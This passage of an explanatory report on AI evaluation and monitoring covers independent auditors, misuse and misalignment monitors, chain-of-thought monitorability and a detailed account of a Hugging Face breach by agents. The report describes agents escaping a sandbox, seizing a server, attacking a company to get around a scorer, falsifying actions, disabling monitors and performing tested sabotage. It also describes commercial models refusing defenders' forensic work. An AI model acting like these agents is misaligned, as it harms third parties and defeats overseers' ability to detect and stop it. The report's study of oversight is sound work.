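An outsider could not have calculated this figure. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included models that the company had not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

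METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If that is right, then without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

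Interviews and polls had to be interpreted more cautiously than the scores. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast, for example, may still wait just as long for a training run.

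METR also listed reasons to doubt its main figure. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But further automation could speed up research more than the figure suggests. METR found no sign of an obstacle that would halt progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and had no confidence in this conclusion.

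Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions.

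His safety argument is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up research could increase the danger METR was studying. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the same redactions protect its commercial advantage. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence even when they had all of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. METR could estimate the speed-up, but Anthropic still decided whether that estimate had any consequences under its policy.

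### Money, ties and dismissals

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a call for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported their minimum conditions, which were that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

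These conditions would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture a fixed fee. Anthropic says it is funding the work directly because the work is urgent, and that governments or a shared fund should pay for it in the long term. Until then, even if its fee does not depend on any single result, Accenture has a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied, because Anthropic may otherwise not renew the contract. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as useful experience, but it gives Accenture a commercial interest in customers trusting AI products.

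Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, a combined average of about $400 million a year. That is far more than METR raised in its record fundraising. If the plan goes ahead, a developer will be paying the best-funded evaluator of frontier models.

Goodfire's position is also awkward because of its ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company's researchers debug their models is different from checking the company's claims for the public.

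METR avoids the payment problem by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, and it planned to use its own funds for its part of the work at Anthropic. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field where people move between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure of financial relationships and imposing waiting periods on people who move in either direction. But waiting periods would make it harder for evaluators to hire people who know how the companies work, and METR is already short of researchers.

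An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to get access. OpenAI, for example, has to approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs some screening before it gives outsiders access to its most valuable systems, but it could also use that screening to keep out a capable critic. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms so that companies can't choose an auditor who will favour them. OpenAI instead agreed different terms with each assessor, which Mother Jones criticised as incompatible with a truly independent investigation.

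OpenAI added to the distrust by dismissing three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio's account gives no reason for the dismissals, so it is not evidence that OpenAI dismissed the three for helping outsiders or for their views.

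Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder. Outsiders rely on employees to explain unfamiliar systems and tell them where to look, and OpenAI lost someone who had done this during its most serious known incident. Other employees may also become more careful about what they tell assessors.

### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that this had been an overpromise and that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back" the phrase. In his view, embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, instead of being hired for a specific job. Von Arx objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work.

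The messages would be useful because people often write things in them that never reach a formal report, such as doubts about a test result or complaints about a deadline. They also contain private remarks and trade secrets, which may explain OpenAI's reluctance.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord but, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's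 pledge.

The access falls short of Altman's pledge, though it goes well beyond what most outside testers had before. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI is right that nobody has settled what an embedded evaluator should see, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But the critics were holding OpenAI to Altman's own words, which are clear without an industry standard.

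Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not agreed on the details.

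## How models are monitored while they are in use

Embedded evaluators examine a developer for a few weeks or months, but monitoring is continuous, and the developers' own software and staff do nearly all of it. They look for misuse, where a person asks a model for help with something harmful, and misalignment, where an agent does something harmful that its user did not ask for.

### One request to a public model

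Someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a virus in a laboratory could be a student, a vaccine researcher or a person planning an attack. GPT-6 Astra's system card describes how OpenAI handles such requests.

A fast classifier first checks only whether the conversation touches on biological and chemical dangers or on cybersecurity. Most conversations don't, and get no further checks. The question about viruses does, so a slower and more capable model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if it falls into a high-risk category. A textbook explanation of how viruses reproduce would probably get through, but help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus might not. OpenAI restricts that kind of advice even though most people who want it have good reasons.

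For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. If the activity suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check finishes, then either blocks the answer or resumes it.

Blocking affects only one answer, so OpenAI also looks at the whole account. It sends accounts that reach a certain level of risk to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. The reviewer must judge intent from a pattern of requests, which is hard because a security consultant and a criminal may ask for the same things. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, withdraw help with advanced biology or hacking, or suspend or ban the user. It can also invite the user to apply for "trusted access", a programme that gives verified researchers more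 freedom.

Many people use a model through another company's app. The model's developer may then see only that company's account, and suspending it would cut off everyone who uses the app. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each person's requests so that OpenAI can act against one user without affecting the others.

A developer can also refer a case to the police, the company whose app the person used, or others who can act outside the developer's own product. This matters most when the danger would continue after the person loses access to the model, since a banned user keeps what they have learned.

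### One task of a developer's own agent

If an engineer at OpenAI asks an internal agent to repair failing software, the agent may work for hours with access to the company's code, so the monitoring has to follow a long series of actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built after the attack on Hugging Face.

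Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are AI systems that use more computing power. The investigators review the record of the model's work, including its actions and any available chain of thought, for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

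Monitoring also has to rank findings by severity. When OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its employees' coding tasks, its monitor rated misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not have expected and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader plan against people's intentions. OpenAI says only false alarms and staged tests have ever triggered level 4.

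Minor misbehaviour is far more common. Besides Astra's 34 serious flags, the monitor flagged it at level 1 or 2 in about 7,400 of the tasks (13.62%). Typical minor cases include an agent overstating its confidence or its success. Only about one flag in 200 is serious, so what staff see depends largely on the ranking.

When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible rule because it calls for a pause, rather than more discussion, when the teams are unsure.

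Monitoring is still slow compared with an agent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects the activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to respond. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour even if everyone met the target. They don't always meet it. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run only after about two and a half hours, although a person had begun reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

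### Holding an action or reviewing it afterwards

A prior check holds an action until software or a person has cleared it, so it can prevent the action itself. A later review examines the record after the action has gone ahead. It is too late to prevent that action, but it can prevent the next one, for example by stopping an agent that has deleted one database before it deletes others.

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring reviews the work of its own agents and its customers' agents as they run. It can automatically pause or end a conversation when it finds something serious. In some products, the user can then look at what the agent did and decide whether it should continue. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitoring identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. A recorded block does not confirm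 that the work has stopped either, so customers have to check their own systems.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that checks actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier examines each action the agent tries to take with a tool for risks such as mass deletion of files, leaks of sensitive data and malicious code. Actions that seem safe go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action as risky, the agent has to find another approach. Anthropic also describes a separate program that scans files and web pages for hidden instructions from an attacker before the agent reads them.

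Checking an agent's actions with a classifier slows the agent and sometimes blocks harmless work. In a hypothetical task of 1,000 actions, two-second checks would add about 33 minutes, and a classifier that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions would interrupt the agent about ten times. Some interruptions would delay the agent only briefly, but others might lead it to choose a worse method or leave the task unfinished.

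A human check is much slower. At 30 seconds per action, a person would need more than eight hours to approve the same task. People also tend to stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This doesn't prove that people approve carelessly, since a single action is usually harmless and a plan offers more to disagree with. But a prior check can't prevent harm when the user has switched it off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

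Another weakness of prior checks is that they happen before anyone knows what will follow an action. Copying a customer list to another folder might be part of a backup or the first step of a theft. A later reviewer can see the whole sequence. It therefore makes sense to hold for checking the few actions that nobody can reverse, such as payments and deletions, and to review the others afterwards. OpenAI similarly advises its customers to keep human approval for actions with serious consequences.

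### A hundred harmful conversations in ten million

Whether a check comes before or after the action, most of its alerts are likely to be false if harmful behaviour is rare. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones:

true alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

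false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of alerts that are real = 95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of all conversations correctly. There are about 100,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than there are harmful conversations.

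If a person needs five minutes to review an alert, this monitor creates about 840 hours of work. A reviewer who reads alerts for eight hours a day will find fewer than one real case a day on average, and will come to expect that the next alert is false too. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal:

| False alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time at five minutes each |
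|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 840 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% | 91 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% | 16 hours |

The table holds the catch rate at 95%, which is optimistic. Developers usually reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it miss more real cases.

This is why both OpenAI and Anthropic put a second, more careful classifier behind the first. Suppose the second one confirms 95% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones. About 90 real and 100 false alerts would then reach a person, who could read them all in two days, but five more harmful conversations would get through. The calculation assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag harmless questions about poisons, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

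The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on how it responds to them. Blocking 10,000 harmless answers out of 10 million is a small nuisance, so software can do it alone. Suspending 10,000 innocent customers to catch 95 guilty ones would be much worse.

Looking at whole accounts rather than single conversations reduces the problem of false alarms. If errors were independent, a harmless user who has 100 conversations, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, would set off three or more alerts only about once in 6,500 cases. Errors aren't independent, because a virologist who asks about viruses every day may set off the same false alarm each time. Trusted access programmes exist partly for such people.

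### What developers have published

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on misuse classifiers. It trained the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. These classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they also made the model refuse 0.38% more harmless requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

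The newer version needs only about 1% more computing, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A simple classifier screens the model's internal activity in every exchange, using calculations the model already makes. Only suspicious exchanges go to the classifiers that need more computing, which assess the question and answer together. In a month of traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

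The underlying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), defines the 0.05% differently, as the share of all traffic that the system flagged. The figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a developer runs a system on real traffic to see what it would flag. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the two definitions are nearly equivalent. At this rate, 10 million exchanges would still produce 5,000 flags.

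False alarms are fairly easy to count because reviewers can read what the system flagged. Catch rates are much harder to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the system missed. Developers therefore attack their own systems. Anthropic reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts against the newer classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it can't show how the system would do against attacks that none of the testers thought of.

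Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on its internal agents and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the greatest risk, and did not monitor all other work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all internal use of Astra with tools.

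OpenAI extended similar monitoring to public use when it released Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools, though the system card describes some limits. OpenAI doesn't apply it to one of its interfaces for programmers, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some other requests, the system can alert the customer but cannot automatically stop the conversation. OpenAI has also agreed not to retain some customers' data, so the alerts they receive may not include a reason.

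OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because recognising a dangerous question takes much less work than following an agent through a long task.

### Chains of thought that reveal less

Monitoring for misalignment depends heavily on the chain of thought, because an agent's purpose is often unclear from its actions. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the information it has.

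OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced the same day that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there.

The first finding comes from tests in which Astra did a task and a second model, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the researchers slipped a hint into some tasks and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. They knew the truth and could count the monitor's mistakes. They also varied what it could see:

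| What the monitor could see | Result for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Worse at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and answers only | Better |
| Everything | Worse at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought that often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it nearly disappeared. In other tests it remained because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that the hint had influenced. OpenAI doesn't regard the decline as proof of deliberate concealment. A capable model may simply need to write less, since Astra could do much harder tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could.

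OpenAI measured how well models could control their reasoning by giving them instructions about its style or content, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

OpenAI also told Astra to carry out secret sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems. A very sensitive monitor with access to the full record caught almost all of it. The monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and sometimes did not give the sabotage a high enough priority to page the security team. The base rate probably explains part of this difference. The sensitive monitor could raise many false alarms because nobody had to respond to them, whereas a system in daily use has to be more selective.

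OpenAI released Astra anyway. It argued that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respected security restrictions more often than its predecessor. This is a reasonable argument about how likely Astra is to misbehave, but it does less to justify weaker monitoring, which is needed in case the tests of a model's behaviour were wrong. OpenAI itself wrote that if the trend continued in later models, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept further decline beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that its models behave well outside training.

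It is still uncertain why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. Some outside experts were alarmed that it uses looped Transformers, a design that can do more of its computation internally before it writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause the greater control. Fortune (2026) reported that the experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

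Training can also damage monitorability if it rewards or punishes what a model writes in its chain of thought. A model that loses points for admitting to cheating might learn to keep cheating without admitting it. OpenAI tries to avoid such grading but found that it had accidentally done so with several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It saw no clear loss of monitorability in these models but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

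Developers are looking for monitoring methods that depend less on written reasoning. Classifiers that analyse a model's internal activity are the most advanced of these and already do much of the first screening at both companies. OpenAI is also considering "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. Confessions could be useful, but a model that hides something in its reasoning may also hide it in a confession.

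### Outside the monitors' reach

Open-weight models are the largest gap in monitoring. Anyone who downloads one can run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see the conversations, run a classifier or suspend an account. A company that offers the model as an online service can monitor its customers, but those customers can leave and run their own copy. The only safeguards left are those built into the model, such as trained refusals, and further training may remove them. A user banned from a closed model can also switch to an open-weight one, which makes the ban less effective, particularly if the open-weight model is nearly as capable.

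Some of the developers' internal work has also gone unmonitored, including the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's wider rules should bring much of this work under monitoring, but agents now write and start more and more software, and each new program needs monitoring too. OpenAI has found several cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal monitoring in two coding tasks in October 2026. However, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026) said that the monitoring of the agents themselves was unaffected.

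When an agent acts on someone else's system, both its developer and the system's owner have difficulty monitoring what it does. The developer has the agent's commands and the replies it received, but may not know what the commands did to the system. The owner has the system's logs but not the agent's chain of thought, and may not realise that the user was an AI. Mediafax reported that by late September 2026 OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that agents had bypassed their security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways. These organisations depended on OpenAI to search its records and tell them.

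### What outsiders can check

The simplest outside check is to send harmful requests to the finished product and count how many it refuses. SecureBio did this with the version of Astra that has safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%. Those requests were all about biology, so Astra would refuse a much smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

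The test measured the model's own refusals and the outside classifiers together, and SecureBio also counted answers that avoided the substance of the question, so the results can't show how well the monitor works alone. SecureBio has also noted that the answers that get through vary greatly in risk, so a missed refusal isn't always dangerous.

Testers can learn more if they know which safeguard stopped them. OpenAI told four private companies this while they tried to get past Astra's protections. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ones, which it then addressed. Those searches had access to the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard rules, so the companies' failure is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

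Government institutes have tested safeguards in a similar way. In 2025 OpenAI reported joint work with them on protections against biological misuse.

All these tests end when the product refuses or answers, so they can't show whether an alert reached a person, how long that person took to respond or whether anybody suspended the account. Customers who receive alerts about their own agents can compare them with their records. To check anything else, an outsider needs access to the developer's alert records or permission to stage harmful behaviour inside the company and time the response. Embedded evaluators have begun to test monitors from the inside.

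Developers could publish more without helping attackers. They could report the number of alerts, the share that a person reviewed and the typical time until a decision, none of which reveals what the monitors look for. Outsiders could then at least judge whether a company has enough staff to deal with the alerts its software produces.

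## How long detection took in known cases, and who acted

Developers publish few figures on how quickly they respond to alerts, so most evidence on the speed of monitoring comes from incidents. The best documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI realised a week later that its agents had carried out the attack.

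### Warnings from May to early July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment without direct internet access. But all of them could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and agents learned to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

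This began in training, two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the server. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but the report mentions no attempt to stop either.

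On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the server. A security monitor raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack, which was still two weeks away. The monitor detected the activity within about a day, and the responders understood much of what was happening. The people who had the warning chose to let the run continue, so a more sensitive monitor would have made no difference.

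The agents kept using the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While dealing with the outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, withdrew the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the agents' messages were. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server started.

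OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### The weekend of the attack

From 8 to 10 July, agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server and collected already public login details for Hugging Face accounts. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent first obtained confidential information from one of Hugging Face's systems. By Monday, agents had run code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

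Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, including their preparations on other systems. A summary by an IT company, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), breaks them down by day:

| Day | Actions recovered | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 28% |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 71% |
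| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 94% |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 100% |

Most of these actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). But an agent that can try thousands of actions in a weekend needs only a few to succeed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to the company's own AI, a language model that sorts security alerts. Connections between several alerts revealed the intrusion. The security team cut the agents' network access on Monday, after nearly all the recorded activity had taken place. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first release of confidential data.

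Hugging Face could have detected the attack sooner. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the system failed to raise their severity, so nobody recognized the full extent of the attack in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

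It is also unclear how much the cut-off prevented. Activity was already falling because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish. But the remaining agents still had wide access and were copying source code in the first hour of Monday. Hugging Face took the first action that stopped agents inside its systems, and it did so without knowing who had sent them.

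Hugging Face first tried using commercial AI models to work out what the intruders had done. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and the models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. It finished the analysis in hours and says this work would usually take days. It also reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July.

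### What OpenAI learned on 19 and 20 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion into Hugging Face through an alert about a different attack. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, more than eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face, a security monitor flagged unusual use of OpenAI's internal accounts. Agents were by then attacking the company's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, such as keys and credentials, from an OpenAI system, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

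On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced the next day that its models were responsible.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. OpenAI's role looks smaller in the later report, because its monitors had caught a different attack and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm that the two were linked.

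Shutting everything down took much longer than stopping the first runs. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. Staff reported on 23 July that all work with the family of internal models behind the attack had ended, and OpenAI stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version that it had overlooked. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company.

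| Layer | What it detected | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff, late May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | No intervention mentioned in OpenAI's report |
| OpenAI's security monitoring, 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Traced the activity and let the evaluation continue |
| OpenAI's security monitoring, 5 July | A compromised server, after an outage | Rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
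| OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning | Nothing, because they did not cover these tests | Nothing |
| OpenAI's filters against hacking | Nothing, because OpenAI had switched them off to measure full ability | Nothing |
| Hugging Face's security monitoring | The intrusion into its systems | Cut network access on 13 July |
| OpenAI's security monitoring, 19 July | Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

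OpenAI has since started monitoring written reasoning, and says this would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI tuned the new checks with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. The page would also have gone to people like those who received the 27 June alert. The newer rule that staff must pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes may therefore matter more than the better monitoring.

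### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, but invited the investigators back twice in August after they raised questions about the data. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

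On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators also had a copy of the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They estimate that they had records of slightly over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

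They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so only a small fraction took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

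The investigators disagree with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to steal the solutions to their exercises. Hugging Face had also concluded that the agents wanted to cheat, according to a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid answer to any exercise. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had found their answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

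As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. If so, hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around a check that did not exist. The investigators' explanation is better supported than the simpler one because it is based on the agents' reasoning at the time. It also matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed this motive.

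No team could have read all the material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had contained only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 30 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of those agents had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators found no specific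 evidence that it had misled them on purpose but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's slow detection also made the evidence less reliable. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified actions as small experiments in fooling the scorer. The investigators found no case in which an agent had successfully deleted messages or rewritten old records. But agents had gained administrator control of the computers running the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The agents could have altered it in the days when nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack.

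OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders.

A more serious limit is that the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. Its findings are mostly about what the agents did, with very little on why people at OpenAI took so long to stop them. The dates of OpenAI's alerts and decisions therefore come from the company itself, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings. Hugging Face also supplied its own dates. The two companies agree on the main sequence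 of the attack, which is reassuring because each had its own logs. Their times for some of the preparations on 9 July differ by several hours, but that hardly affects a delay of eight days.

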